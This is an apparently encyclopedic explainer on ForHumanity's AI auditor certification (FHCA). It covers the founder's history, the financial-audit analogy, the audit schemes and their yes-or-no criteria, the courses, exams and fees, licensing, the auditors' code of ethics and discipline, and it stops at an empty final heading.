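# ForHumanity University and the ForHumanity Certified Auditor programme

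## The audit system that the certificate belongs to

ForHumanity, a US non-profit organisation, uses the trade name ForHumanity University for its courses and exams in auditing artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The university's website now also uses the name "AI Education and Training Center". A person becomes a ForHumanity Certified Auditor (FHCA) by passing the Foundations exam and at least one exam on a particular set of audit rules, and by accepting ForHumanity's code of ethics. ForHumanity also writes the audit rules. The certificate is part of a larger proposal, Independent Audit of AI Systems, under which outside auditors would check AI systems against public rules, much as financial auditors check company accounts.

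### Origins

Ryan Carrier founded ForHumanity in 2016 after 25 years in finance, the last eight of them running a hedge fund that used AI to help manage its money. In an interview with Kimberly Nevala, host of the podcast *Pondering AI*, Carrier attributed the decision to fear for the future of Carrier's two young sons and to that year's scandals, including Cambridge Analytica and Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which posted racist messages within a day. Carrier thought technology companies did not treat risk management as routine, as finance did. The charity started with a mission statement about reducing the downside risks of AI and, by Carrier's account, "no money and no plan".

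ForHumanity first wrote about its plan for independent audit of AI in 2017. This has been its main work ever since, according to its *Audit Manual for Independent Audit of AI Systems v1.5* (2023), the handbook for firms that carry out the audits. Volunteers help to draft the rules. Under the process set out in ForHumanity's *Independent Audit of AI Systems*, anyone may join and comment on the rules word by word, and ForHumanity decides which suggestions to adopt. It counted more than 1,500 contributors in the 2023 manual and more than 3,200 in its *Guidance on Supporting AAA System Procurement v1.0* (2026). (AAA stands for "AI, algorithmic and autonomous".) These figures are for contributors, not certified auditors.

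Public courses began on 3 January 2022. Carrier, Potkewitz and colleagues (2021) had already told the US standards agency NIST in September 2021, in *Comments of ForHumanity in the Matter of Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, that the organisation trained and certified AI auditors. ForHumanity expected the AI market to grow and expected that "there will be a need for certified auditors to stand up for humanity". The audit system needed certified auditors whether or not the market grew, because only they could conduct audits under its rules.

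### The argument from financial audit

In *Infrastructure of Trust for AI*, Carrier (2021) proposes an audit system for AI modelled on US financial auditing. In 1973, the US accounting industry set up the Financial Accounting Standards Board to write common accounting rules. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, then required listed companies to follow them. Carrier credits the resulting trust in company accounts to third-party rules, certified practitioners and auditors' independence from their clients.

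Common rules set out in advance what a company must prove and let outsiders compare companies. Trained individuals apply those rules consistently across clients. The audit firm is liable if it certifies a client that does not comply, so it has a reason to demand proof. National accreditation bodies and ForHumanity oversee the firm, an arrangement ForHumanity calls "watching the watchers".

In an essay for Communications of the ACM, Carrier addresses Enron, the obvious objection to using financial audit as a model. In 2000 the energy company paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so Andersen was checking its own advice and had an incentive to approve it. Carrier concludes that the failure at Enron was one of independence, not of auditing itself, and ForHumanity's licences require auditing and consulting to be kept separate. Carrier also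 concedes that determined fraud will always defeat a transparent system, and designed the audits for organisations that want to comply.

US securities law has required listed companies to have their accounts audited since the 1930s, so financial auditors had guaranteed demand well before the 1973 board existed. Most companies that use AI, by contrast, can decline an audit. This difference substantially weakens the comparison Carrier made when he told Nevala that AI audit can spread as the financial rules did in the mid-1970s, when companies adopted them voluntarily before the regulator made annual and quarterly reports compulsory. ForHumanity wants governments to remove the difference by making AI audits mandatory.

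*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) describes AI auditing as an emerging industry that lacks agreed standards and official certification bodies. ForHumanity's criteria are a candidate for those standards. The paper, written by people who have carried out audits under New York City's hiring law, also borrows from financial audit and cites ForHumanity as a forerunner.

### Why AI audit would need its own profession

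Carrier's first argument for trained outsiders is that people mean to do things properly but get busy or face a deadline, and that they finish the work when they know somebody will check it. Carrier and colleagues add that corporate self-regulation has a poor record, and they compare the technology industry with accounting before 1973.

In Carrier's view, existing accountants could not simply take over the work, because accounting is narrow and deep while an AI audit covers law, ethics, bias, privacy and cybersecurity. Carrier expects few people to master all of these fields and specialists to work in teams. AI audit knowledge also goes out of date faster. An accountant trained in the 1970s would still find much of that training useful, but Carrier likens the pace of change in AI to a complete rewrite of the tax code every few years. For these reasons, each set of rules has its own exam,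 and auditors must keep studying after they pass. An FHCA who has passed one scheme exam has therefore shown knowledge of that scheme, not of AI auditing in general.

ForHumanity told NIST that it would "plug into" a network of universities and executive education providers to train enough people. The 2023 manual allowed this through one licence for commercial teaching and another for universities. ForHumanity also thought it might one day ask for a degree and an apprenticeship under an existing FHCA, but the manual required neither. A US certified public accountant, by contrast, must pass exams and gain supervised experience.

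### Schemes and yes-or-no criteria

A certification scheme is a set of audit criteria built around one law or subject. The catalogue in ForHumanity's *Projects* includes schemes for the EU AI Act, for privacy laws in places such as Brazil and Bermuda, and for subjects such as cybersecurity and disability inclusion. Some laws have more than one scheme because they put different duties on different parties. The EU AI Act has one for providers, who supply AI systems, and another for deployers, who use them. ForHumanity's *CORE AAA System Governance* makes a general governance scheme a prerequisite for all the others. Schemes can also require one another. A high-risk system that handles personal data in the EU must satisfy both the AI Act scheme and the one for the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, within the same 12 months.

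An audit criterion is a single requirement within a scheme, and the auditor marks it as met or not met. ForHumanity allows no partial certification. It argues that auditors, who carry the liability, tend to presume failure when criteria are vague. Each criterion contains one of three words, which determines what the auditor must see.

| Word | Meaning | What satisfies the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Shall | A requirement that comes from law or regulation, or that protects people and is feasible to meet | Evidence that the organisation meets it |
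| Should | A recommendation | Evidence that the organisation follows it, or a written acceptance of the risk with reasons |
| May | A free choice | A written record of the choice, with its pros and cons |

A "yes" from the auditor can therefore mean different things. In principle, an organisation could reject every "should" in a scheme and still earn the certificate, as long as it documented each refusal and the risk it accepted.

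Each criterion specifies a type of evidence. ForHumanity lists six types in the manual: contracts, correspondence, internal logs or databases, internal procedure manuals, public documents and physical testing. Physical testing covers records of past events, live demonstrations and technical tests, such as inspecting network traffic to confirm that it is encrypted. The audit firm may ask for stronger evidence than the criterion specifies, but not for weaker evidence.

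One requirement from the UK GDPR scheme, which the manual quotes, shows the method at work. It applies to a "controller", the organisation that decides how and why to use personal data, when it obtains an AI component from a "processor", which handles data on its behalf. The controller must document that the component has its own certificate. Suppose that a bank wants to certify its loan-approval system and buys the scoring model from a supplier. The right certificate depends on how the supplier built the model:

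- If the supplier used the personal data of people in the UK, and so acted as a controller itself, it needs the controller certificate.
- If it used no such data, it needs the "standalone" processor certificate.
- If it built the model with the bank, on the bank's behalf or under contract to it, it needs the "integrated" processor certificate.

The auditor would ask the bank for the supplier's certificate, check that it covers this model under the right scheme, and mark the requirement as met or not met. A bank with excellent controls would still fail the requirement if its supplier had no certificate. The auditor would still need to use judgement in some cases. For example, a supplier that built the model under contract to the bank, using UK customers' data, seems to fit both the first description and the third, and the quoted wording does not make clear which takes precedence.

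Version 1.5 of the manual, from August 2023, appears to be the latest edition, but ForHumanity's newer documents differ from it in places. The 2026 procurement guidance sets out criteria in the style of a certification scheme, though it is not one. It lists eight types of evidence, adding employee handbooks and diagrams, and counts staff interviews as a form of physical testing. It defines "shall" and "should" but not "may". It also omits the manual's warning that high-level policies are not enough to prove implementation, although ForHumanity still asks for evidence that procedures are in use.

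One criterion in that guidance requires senior management to add to the purchasing team a group of technical experts trained in subjects such as risk management and bias mitigation. The evidence is an internal log, register or database, which can prove that the company appointed these people and sent them on a course, but not that they could spot a biased product. An auditor who wanted to know whether they could would have to ask for more than the criterion requires.

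### Who does what in an audit

ForHumanity, the first organisation in the chain, writes and maintains the schemes, submits them to regulators willing to consider them, trains and examines individuals, and licenses the firms that use its criteria commercially.

A certification body is the firm that audits an organisation and issues either a certificate or a letter of non-compliance. It needs a ForHumanity licence, FHCAs on its staff and, where the country has a procedure for it, accreditation. Its contract is with the client, but it works on behalf of the public. It does not coach the client during the audit, and it is liable for a false assurance.

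A pre-audit service provider is a consultant who coaches an organisation to prepare for an audit. The consultant works privately for the client, guarantees nothing and carries no liability if the client later fails the audit. The same firm may offer both pre-audit and audit services, but not to the same client within 12 months.

The auditee is the organisation whose AI system is audited. It chooses the system to put forward, discloses all the relevant parts and supplies the evidence. It must also maintain an Algorithmic Risk Committee and an Ethics Committee. A small company may instead assign a committee's duties to one senior officer through a formal letter, but the certification report must then record the added risk. ForHumanity has the certification body draft this letter, although the body may not otherwise help its client.

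A government-approved accreditation service, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, oversees the certification body. It checks that audit firms have the skill and the money to do the work, and publishes lists of approved and suspended firms. The regulator or legislature makes the law, decides which AI systems to prohibit, accepts or rejects the criteria submitted to it and punishes violations.

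The system gives ForHumanity several roles that are split among separate bodies in US financial audit. There, one body writes the accounting rules, state boards license accountants and another board inspects the firms that audit listed companies. ForHumanity writes the criteria, certifies the auditors, licenses the firms, inspects samples of their audit files and hears appeals against its own criteria. It also collects fees when licensees earn revenue from the work. As a check, the design calls for the accreditation service to review ForHumanity regularly, but this applies only where such a service has agreed to take part.

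### Certified people and certified systems

ForHumanity uses the word "certification" for both people and AI systems. It certifies people itself, based on exams and a promise to follow its code. It calls the FHCA its "gold standard" and also offers introductory and specialist certificates, which do not make the holder an FHCA. A certification body certifies each AI system based on evidence about that system, whose boundaries the contract defines. The system's certificate normally lasts 12 months, but the body can withdraw it earlier, for instance after a data breach or if the system drifts from its stated purpose.

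The manual allows FHCAs to conduct audits under contract with an accredited certification body, so a freelance FHCA cannot certify a company's AI system alone. Hiring an FHCA does not certify a company's system either, as the FHCA may well have been hired to help the company prepare for an audit.

BABL AI's *Conducting third-party audits for automated employment decision tools* describes how the audit firm uses the credential. It audits software that scores, ranks or screens people for hiring or promotion, and its auditors are FHCAs under ForHumanity's scheme for New York City's bias audit law. They follow ForHumanity's code of ethics and also draw on two standards from the accounting profession for audit evidence and assurance.

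## Choosing courses, passing the exams and paying for them

To become a ForHumanity Certified Auditor, a candidate must take the online course Foundations of Independent Audit of AI Systems and pass its exam, then do the same for a course on one certification scheme. ForHumanity publishes a course catalogue but no price list, and its fullest account of the exams dates from August 2023.

### From registration to the final exam

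A student creates an account on the university's website and receives a confirmation email with instructions for joining Moodle, the platform that hosts the courses. ForHumanity tells students to register on Zoom before they log in to Moodle, and it runs a help desk for people who cannot connect. Its Slack channels are open only to people who join ForHumanity itself, a separate step that includes a welcome meeting.

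Students should take Foundations first and may then take the other courses in any order. Most lectures are recordings, so students can usually start at any time. Under the 2023 audit manual, ForHumanity teaches each new course live, records it, and attaches a quiz of about ten questions to each recording. A student must score 70% on every quiz before sitting the final exam. A course on cognitive bias that opened in April 2026 has 26 lectures, so it would have about 260 quiz questions if each lecture has one quiz.

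The final exam is closed-book and proctored. In 2023, ForHumanity held an exam window on most Fridays, at varying times, and students could sit the final for any course in the same window. It does not appear to have confirmed this timetable since, and the current catalogue gives no exam dates. Anyone with a deadline should ask the help desk for the next date before starting a course.

The 70% mark applies to the quizzes. ForHumanity's manual does not give the final exam's pass mark, length, number of questions or retake rules, so an employer cannot tell from it how hard the exam is. The exam is supervised, which makes cheating harder, but it is also closed-book, so it mainly tests what candidates remember. Neither the manual nor the catalogue mentions a practice audit.

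ForHumanity gives no typical time from registration to certificate. *Paul Crafer*, ForHumanity's profile of one of its Fellows, gives one example. Crafer joined in August 2024, passed Foundations in September and became an FHCA for the EU AI Act in December. Crafer was changing careers and had also enrolled in courses at two business schools, so someone with a full-time job might well need longer.

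### What the main courses teach

Foundations covers the audit system as a whole. Students read ForHumanity's papers on the roles in an audit, on its "infrastructure of trust" and on ethics committees. They also study what ForHumanity calls the "non-normative" parts of its schemes and manuals, meaning the explanations and procedures that surround the audit criteria. The scheme courses teach the criteria. Someone who has passed only Foundations should be able to explain who does what in an audit, but has not studied the requirements of any particular law.

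The course on CORE AAA System Governance teaches the general scheme on which ForHumanity builds its others. ForHumanity describes it as its "most critical and foundational certification" and divides it into 16 pillars of governance, oversight and accountability. The course description does not name the pillars, but the 2026 procurement guidance, which ForHumanity wrote to fit with the CORE schemes, gives some idea of what they cover. Its headings include risk management, bias mitigation, explainability, human oversight, incident management and monitoring after a system goes into use. The guidance has more than 30 headings, several of them specific to purchasing, so they are not a list of the pillars.

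ForHumanity calls CORE a prerequisite for all its schemes, but this rule applies to organisations that want their AI system certified. Students do not have to take CORE before another course. The one exception is a hiring course, for which they need either the CORE or the EU AI Act course to become a ForHumanity Certified Auditor (FHCA).

The GDPR course prepares students for the exam on the UK GDPR scheme. For each criterion, it explains how an organisation can comply and what counts as compliance. The scheme has separate versions for controllers and for the two kinds of processor, but the catalogue lists only one course, and ForHumanity does not specify which versions it covers. ForHumanity has no separate course on the EU GDPR, although it has written schemes for it. An auditor with clients in France or Germany should ask whether the UK certificate is enough.

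The EU AI Act course also covers every criterion in its scheme. ForHumanity began drafting that scheme in April 2021, according to ForHumanity's *EU AI Act*, and revised it as the law changed. Students learn to define which system an audit covers and check it against the criteria. ForHumanity developed these criteria alongside its work with the European standards committee for AI and describes EU approval as a future step. The scheme has separate versions for providers and deployers, but the catalogue again lists only one course.

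ForHumanity aims the EU AI Act course at consultants and company employees as well as auditors. They can all earn the same credential, so a ForHumanity Certified Auditor (FHCA) may never have intended to conduct an audit.

### Other scheme courses

Five more courses lead to an FHCA in their own subject:

- The Children's Code course covers the UK's data protection rules for online services that children are likely to use. Students combine it with an earlier set of ForHumanity lectures on the code.
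- The Digital Services Act course covers the EU's law on online platforms, including its requirement for independent audits. It also shows how the scheme incorporates ForHumanity's rules on children and disability.
- The course on India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act covers notice and consent, people's rights over their data and transfers abroad, along with general subjects such as risk management.
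- The cybersecurity course teaches a scheme that ForHumanity designed as an addition to its others. The criteria centre on a cybersecurity lead for AI, who in most organisations reports to the chief information security officer.
- The disability inclusion and accessibility course compares equality requirements in the EU, the UK and the US. It also covers adjustments for individual users, web accessibility guidelines and the reporting of harmful incidents.

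In 2023, ForHumanity listed five subjects in which a person could become an FHCA. Its catalogue now has ten, counting both hiring courses. CORE, cybersecurity, the Indian law and the newer hiring course are missing from the earlier version of the catalogue. Both versions give a launch date of 3 January 2022, so that date doesn't show how old a course is.

ForHumanity also doesn't teach every scheme it has written. For example, it lists privacy schemes for California, Brazil, Bermuda and Dubai's financial centre, but the catalogue has no course on any of them. This most affects specialists in those laws, who could become FHCAs only in another subject.

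### Certificates that do not make the holder an FHCA

The FHCA is a higher qualification than ForHumanity's "expert" credentials, although "expert" sounds more senior than "certified auditor". ForHumanity's 2023 manual lists risk management as a subject in which people can become certified experts, but its certifications page describes AI Risk Management as an introductory certificate for executives who want general knowledge. An employer who sees "ForHumanity expert" on a CV should therefore ask which course the person passed.

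The risk management course teaches students to identify, evaluate and treat the risks of an AI system and to record whatever risk remains. It includes templates for risk assessments and shows how the method fits with ISO 31000, the international standard for risk management. The course would suit someone who runs a company's risk process, even if the company never has an audit.

Algorithm Ethics prepares people to sit on the ethics committees that ForHumanity requires audited organisations to have. Students learn to recognise and decide ethical questions that arise in an AI system, and graduates earn an expert accreditation.

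The cognitive bias course describes more than 240 forms of bias in human thinking, with examples from AI systems and ways to reduce the risk. It leads to an "expert badge" and is compulsory for a further credential, Certified Ethics Officer. The catalogue does not list the other requirements. They probably include Algorithm Ethics, because ForHumanity's *Ethical Oversight* calls for ethics officers with training in that subject and in fundamental rights. Ethics officers must also support their organisation's shared moral framework where it differs from their own. They serve the organisation, unlike auditors, who are supposed to serve the public.

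Two abbreviations add to the confusion because ForHumanity doesn't spell them out, and neither means FHCA. The catalogue puts "FHTE" before the title of the risk management course, and the "E" probably stands for "expert". "FHCC" appears next to the exam on ForHumanity's unfinished page for Foundations. The page is headed "ForHumanity Certified", which would explain the first three letters but not the last.

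### An example: auditing hiring software

Suppose a recruiter in Dublin wants to audit hiring software and has no ForHumanity certificates. The catalogue has two courses on automated employment decision tools (AEDTs), which score, rank or screen people for jobs. The courses differ in scope and in what a student needs for the FHCA.

| | AEDT course | New York City bias-audit course |
|---|---|---|
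| Subject | More than 65 uses of AI, from looking for a job to leaving one | Tools that search for, screen, filter or select job candidates |
| Main legal setting | The EU AI Act, in the scheme's EU version | New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 |
| Needed for the FHCA | Foundations, an FHCA in CORE or the EU AI Act, and this course | Foundations and this course |
| Result without an earlier FHCA | Expert certificate | FHCA |

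The AEDT course takes five weeks. If the recruiter takes it straight after Foundations and passes, they earn an expert certificate. To become an FHCA for AEDTs, the recruiter should first pass either the CORE or the EU AI Act exam. ForHumanity does not explain whether someone who passes AEDT first can later exchange the expert certificate for an FHCA.

The rule makes sense because an auditor who knew only the AEDT criteria could not complete an audit. Those criteria cover the particular risks of each kind of tool, while the general requirements for governance and oversight are in the CORE and EU AI Act schemes. ForHumanity's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT) Use Case Definitions* (2026), a January draft, therefore rules out an audit under the AEDT scheme alone.

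The draft sorts the uses into 14 categories, including recruiting, pay, monitoring, disciplinary action and career progression. The recruiting and hiring category contains 14 kinds of tool, such as CV scoring, screening chatbots, personality tests and analysis of a candidate's social media. The number of uses has risen slightly since the project began in February 2023. ForHumanity's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* gives 62, while the catalogue gives "65+".

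An auditor applies only the criteria for the uses the audit covers. For example, the recruiter's first client might sell a product that scores CVs, analyses video interviews and recommends a starting salary. The auditor would apply the criteria for CV scoring and video interviews, which fall under recruiting and hiring, and those for salary recommendations, which fall under pay and benefits. The other 12 categories would not apply.

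The EU AI Act scheme is probably the better first choice for work in Dublin, because the Act treats most AI used in recruitment and staff management as high-risk. CORE would suit someone who expects clients in many countries. The January draft accepts either one alongside the AEDT scheme, which seems to conflict with ForHumanity's description of CORE as a prerequisite for everything. ForHumanity also suggests adding its GDPR, disability and cybersecurity schemes, but the recruiter would probably leave those subjects to colleagues.

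The New York course is a shorter route that requires no earlier FHCA. Auditors from at least one firm, BABL AI, hold this certificate, but its scope is much narrower. ForHumanity's *NYC Bias Audit* defines the tools it covers as systems that help decide which candidates advance, or that hire people directly. The client's CV scoring and video interviews would fit this definition, but its salary recommendations apparently would not. Software that monitors staff or allocates their shifts would also fall outside it.

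ForHumanity started work on its New York criteria in 2020, before the city passed its law. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) states that employers and employment agencies may not use such a tool in the city without a bias audit and the required notices. ForHumanity's page still lists version 1.0 of the criteria as "in progress". The course's catalogue entry describes the FHCA in general and hardly mentions what students learn about New York. Before choosing this course for work in the city, a candidate should ask whether the lectures cover the 2023 guidance.

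### What it costs

ForHumanity has no public price list for its courses, exams, retakes or renewals. Its website still carries its launch text from January 2022, which describes what it would charge for but gives no amounts. ForHumanity promised then that the Foundations course would always be free, and said it would charge for certification exams. The GDPR and Children's Code courses were free for the first round of teaching, after which ForHumanity planned to charge for the classes and exams. It also promised discounts for students and for "students from less-developed countries".

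The 2023 manual adds only that certification "requires the payment of fees". ForHumanity has not said publicly which of the newer courses, such as CORE or AEDT, are free to attend.

The only price that appears online is unreliable. ForHumanity's page for Foundations lists "120,00 € tax excl." and a length of two days, or 14 hours. But most of the page is Latin filler text, and it includes an invitation to claim a Microsoft certification badge, evidently left over from a template. The page is undated, and it is unclear whether the €120 is for the course or the exam. If it is the course fee, it contradicts the promise that Foundations is always free.

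The recruiter's total is therefore unknown, but the table shows the number of fees, assuming that the Foundations course is still free, each certificate requires one exam and the recruiter passes every exam at the first attempt.

| Goal | Exam fees | Courses that may also carry a fee |
|---|---|---|
| FHCA for the New York City bias audit | 2 | 1 |
| Expert certificate in AEDTs | 2 | 1 |
| FHCA for AEDTs, through CORE or the EU AI Act | 3 | 2 |

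On the full AEDT route, the recruiter would pay for one more exam, and possibly one more course, than for the expert certificate. The recruiter would gain two FHCA subjects in return, either of which could lead to audit work. Before paying for the first exam, the recruiter should ask ForHumanity for a written quote for the whole route, including tax, any discount and the price of a retake.

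## What a certified auditor may and must do

An FHCA can do paid work under ForHumanity's schemes either as an auditor or as a pre-audit adviser. The *ForHumanity Certified Auditors (FHCA) Code of Ethics* applies the same duties to both roles. A ForHumanity committee chaired by Joshua Bucheli wrote the code in 2022.

### Licences

Work in either role must be covered by a licence as well as the certificate. A business needs a licence if it bases its dealings with a client on a scheme and gets revenue, or something similar, in return. An FHCA employed by a licensed firm works under the firm's licence. If the recruiter in Dublin set up alone to prepare companies for AEDT audits, the recruiter's business would need its own licence. A consultant does not need one to give general advice on AI governance that is not aimed at a ForHumanity certificate.

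ForHumanity offers four types of licence:

- one for certification bodies and pre-audit service providers
- one for platforms, technology and software tools
- one for commercial teaching
- one for universities, which covers academic and research use as well as commercial use of a certification course

The fee is due when the licensee receives revenue, so a firm with no clients apparently owes nothing. ForHumanity's manual does not state the percentage. ForHumanity offers every licensee the same terms and does not negotiate, so a sole consultant should find out the rate before quoting a price to a first client.

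A licensee must also have FHCAs on its staff. ForHumanity's *Licensee*, the public list of licence holders, suggests that ForHumanity has not always insisted on this. In September 2024 the list had eight licensees, mostly small firms and individuals. One licensee, Dragonfly, wrote that it did not plan to have certified staff in the short term and would use associates from ForHumanity's community. Another licensee's contact had only the Foundations certificate. The registration numbers look like dates and times, and the latest is from January 2023, so ForHumanity may have added no licensees in the following 20 months.

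The list may also be incomplete. In AI Data Analytics Network's *Interview with Ryan Carrier, The Executive Director and Founder of ForHumanity*, Carrier spoke of "numerous groups" with licences, and BABL AI, whose auditors are FHCAs, is not on the list. The list also does not show which type of licence each firm holds. A company looking for an auditor should ask to see the licence itself.

The audit logo is no better a guide. Under ForHumanity's *Authored work acceptable use standards*, a licensee that displays the logo must make clear whether it has passed an audit, sells audits or helps others to pass them. It must also print a disclaimer stating that the marks show that "the company or product has undergone an IAAIS audit" (IAAIS is ForHumanity's abbreviation for its audit system). That statement would be false for a consultancy that only sells advice.

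### Independence from the client

The rule against auditing and advising the same client within 12 months applies to the whole firm, including its contractors and subcontractors. An audit firm also may not sell an audit client any other service. ForHumanity traces its independence rules to Sarbanes-Oxley, the US law that followed the Enron scandal. ForHumanity's ban on other services is stricter than the US law, which prohibits a list of services and lets a company's audit committee approve others.

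ForHumanity's manual is less clear about whether an adviser may audit a former client after the 12 months are over. Its licensing rules imply that the adviser may, but its list of roles bars an adviser from auditing a client and mentions no time limit.

Bucheli's code also bans payments that would distort an audit. An FHCA may not accept a fee that depends on the client passing, or pay anyone a referral fee for bringing in an audit client. The second ban covers only paying for referrals, so an auditor who took a commission for sending a company to a consultant would not break that rule.

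Such an auditor might break the licence's anti-collusion rule, under which audit firms and advisers may not "regularly guide clients to each other excessively". ForHumanity worries that two firms in a steady partnership would grow comfortable with each other's methods and check less carefully. But it doesn't define "regularly" or "excessively", so a firm that gets a third of its audit clients from one consultancy cannot tell whether it has broken the rule. ForHumanity would be unlikely to accept wording this vague in an audit criterion.

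An FHCA also may not audit a company where a close or dependent relative is a director or officer. They may not act as an audited company's advocate in a lawsuit or lobby for legislation on its behalf. These bans come from a list of 17 kinds of inappropriate behaviour, ranked roughly by severity, with false statements about compliance first. Fees that depend on a pass come eleventh, below breach of contract. That ranking is odd, because such fees give the auditor a direct reason to make a false statement.

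### Duty to the public

An FHCA's first duty under the code is to the public, ahead of the client and the employer. An auditor must be prepared to lose a business relationship and to put the independence of an audit before personal financial security. FHCAs must also set fair prices, so that more organisations can afford an audit. The code's other four principles are trust, independence, confidentiality and professionalism.

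This duty does not allow an auditor to fail a client for reasons outside the criteria. In one case in the code's appendix, a company has found a loophole that lets it satisfy every requirement and still do the damage the audit was supposed to prevent. The auditor must report the company as compliant. The auditor should then tell the Ethics Committee about the loophole, so that ForHumanity can close it in a later version. (The code says "auditee" here, almost certainly a slip for "auditor", since the company has little reason to report itself.) Until then, members of the public who rely on the certificate would not be protected.

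The same logic works against companies that did nothing wrong. If a supplier changes its software after the client has audited it, and the change introduces bias, the client is non-compliant. The auditor records the circumstances in the report.

The code is harder to apply to an FHCA who works as an adviser. Advisers work privately for their clients, yet the code also requires them to put humanity first. They must report coercion or misconduct by a client to their own firm's compliance officer. None of the appendix's cases covers an adviser who discovers that a client's system is hurting people and that the client would prefer not to disclose it.

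### Hard choices and what to report

For difficult decisions, Bucheli recommends five steps, abbreviated as SCIAR:

1. Stop if a situation feels wrong, and take time before deciding.
2. Consider which of the options fits ForHumanity's values best.
3. Inquire, by asking managers or other FHCAs or by consulting the code, the audit criteria and ForHumanity's guidance.
4. Act on the decision, and write down the reasoning behind it.
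5. Reflect afterwards on how it turned out.

The method is a rule of thumb and cannot settle a dispute, but a reviewer can check the written record from the fourth step. An FHCA may consult managers in the third step, including the client's, but asking the client's managers would be unwise if the client is the problem.

Some matters must go further than the FHCA's own judgement:

| What the FHCA encounters | Who should hear about it |
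|---|---|
| Coercion, a conflict of interest, or a leak of client data on the auditor's side | ForHumanity's Ethics Committee and the ethics committee or officer of the FHCA's own organisation |
| Misconduct by a client | The firm's compliance officer and, according to one passage, ForHumanity's Ethics Committee |
| Wilful misconduct by another FHCA in work that depends on ForHumanity's material | ForHumanity's Ethics Committee and the firm's compliance officer |
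| A firm that does not give its FHCAs adequate compliance support | The firm first, then ForHumanity's Ethics Committee if the firm does not fix the problem |
| A deliberate attempt to get round a "shall" requirement | The regulator, where local law requires a report |
| An ethical question that the code does not resolve | The Ethics Committee of either ForHumanity or the employer |

An FHCA who sees another FHCA break the code should first point out the relevant passage and help to put things right. If that is impossible, the FHCA who broke the code has a few days to approach the Ethics Committee before the one who saw the breach does so.

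A report to ForHumanity may well disclose a client's confidential information. The code permits this, because an FHCA's other responsibilities override the duty of confidentiality where they conflict. The client's contract might not permit it, so an FHCA should settle this before the audit starts.

### An example: auditing one's own work

The appendix describes five threats to an auditor's independence and prescribes the same response to each. The threats are having a financial or other interest in the client, having helped create the work under audit, promoting the client, being close to its staff or directors, and being intimidated by its management.

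Suppose an FHCA at a consultancy writes a hospital group's procedure for monitoring its triage software, then joins a licensed audit firm. Fourteen months after finishing the procedure, the FHCA is assigned to audit that software. The 12-month rule no longer bars the FHCA from the audit, but the threat of self-review has no time limit, and the hospital group still uses the procedure.

Before looking at any evidence, the FHCA considers what the job involves. One of the criteria requires a monitoring procedure, so the FHCA would have to judge their own work. They then consult the code and their manager. Under the code, auditors are to withdraw whenever they "feel" that circumstances prevent them from being objective, so the decision depends largely on the conscience of the person with the conflict. A confident FHCA might feel objective despite the conflict. The separate duty to report conflicts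 of interest is a safeguard because it applies however the auditor feels.

The FHCA therefore withdraws, writes down the reasons, and reports the matter to ForHumanity's Ethics Committee by email or through the form on its website. The report must give the context and explain the dilemma. The FHCA also informs the audit firm's own ethics officer.

From then on, the FHCA may not audit the hospital group without the committee's permission. The committee decides by majority vote and promises to act in a "timely manner", but has no deadline. Another FHCA at the firm can probably carry out the audit, since the advice to the hospital group came from the consultancy. If the audit firm had given the advice itself within the past 12 months, nobody there could take over.

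An FHCA who carries out an audit without disclosing a conflict of interest risks suspension or loss of the certificate, even if the procedure was excellent and the result was right, because failure to disclose is an offence in itself.

### Keeping the certificate

FHCAs reaffirm their commitment to the code every year through quarterly quizzes on it. ForHumanity promises to run yearly training on how to use the code in daily work. FHCAs must also keep up with changes to the audit criteria and to the law in the subjects they have passed.

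Neither the code nor the manual's section on FHCAs sets a number of hours for this continuing education, or explains what happens to someone who fails or misses a quiz. ForHumanity does set a minimum for staff of audited companies who design and oversee a certified AI system. They need at least two to three hours of training a year on subjects such as automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. The original exam certificate cannot show whether an FHCA's knowledge is current, so an employer who wants to know should ask for recent training records.

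The 2022 text appears to be the latest version of the code. In April 2026, the *Code of Ethics* page on ForHumanity's website still had the same introduction, including the promise of annual updates. The committee can reconfirm the text without changing it, so it may have reviewed the code each year.

Bucheli's code refers repeatedly to a second document, a Code of Professional Conduct, which is supposed to explain, for example, how a merger between two firms affects their independence. ForHumanity's manual instead cites a single "Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct v1.0". ForHumanity does not appear to have published the professional rules under either name. Its *Code of Conduct* is a different text, for the volunteers who help to write audit rules. An FHCA can lose the certificate for breaking either code, so a candidate should ask for both before agreeing to them.

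### Discipline

ForHumanity's Ethics Committee handles complaints against FHCAs and licensed firms. Anyone can complain, including regulators and members of the public. The committee must have at least five members, two or more of whom sit on ForHumanity's board. The executive director may not be a member. The committee can call witnesses and ask for evidence, and it keeps its proceedings confidential.

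For an individual, the possible sanctions are:

- a spoken or written warning
- public censure, with a plan to put things right
- a temporary suspension that ends automatically, with further training
- a suspension that lasts until the FHCA successfully applies for reinstatement
- a permanent bar

The committee can impose any of these sanctions without first imposing a lesser one, depending on how serious the misconduct was, and it may consider intent, past record and character witnesses. The board must confirm a permanent sanction. Firms face similar penalties against their licences. If ForHumanity permanently bars a firm, the bar extends to its directors and officers, who may not hold such a post at any other licensed firm.

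ForHumanity has committed to publishing sanctions on its website and in the database where people can look up FHCAs and licensees, and it may also issue a press release. The code makes no exception for warnings, so they could become public too. ForHumanity does not appear to have published a sanction against any FHCA or licensee.

Bucheli's code is unclear about whether an FHCA who loses the certificate can appeal. One passage allows an appeal to the executive director, the board or both. Under another, the committee's findings are final, and a third leaves the committee or the board to tell the person whether an appeal is available and how it would work. If the first passage prevails, the executive director could overturn the committee's decision despite being barred from the committee. The rule for volunteers is clearer, since someone excluded by either the executive director or the board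 can appeal to the other. An FHCA whose income depends on the certificate has more to lose than a volunteer and should get the appeal procedure in writing.

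## How many hold the certificate and who recognises it

ForHumanity does not publish enrolment figures for its courses or the number of FHCAs, either in total or by scheme. It reported more than 3,100 contributors in its January 2026 draft on hiring tools, but these are volunteers who did not have to pass an exam. The contributor count is also rough. In their 2021 letter to NIST, Carrier and colleagues put the size of the community at over 400, over 450 and over 500 people within three pages.

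### Finding and checking a holder

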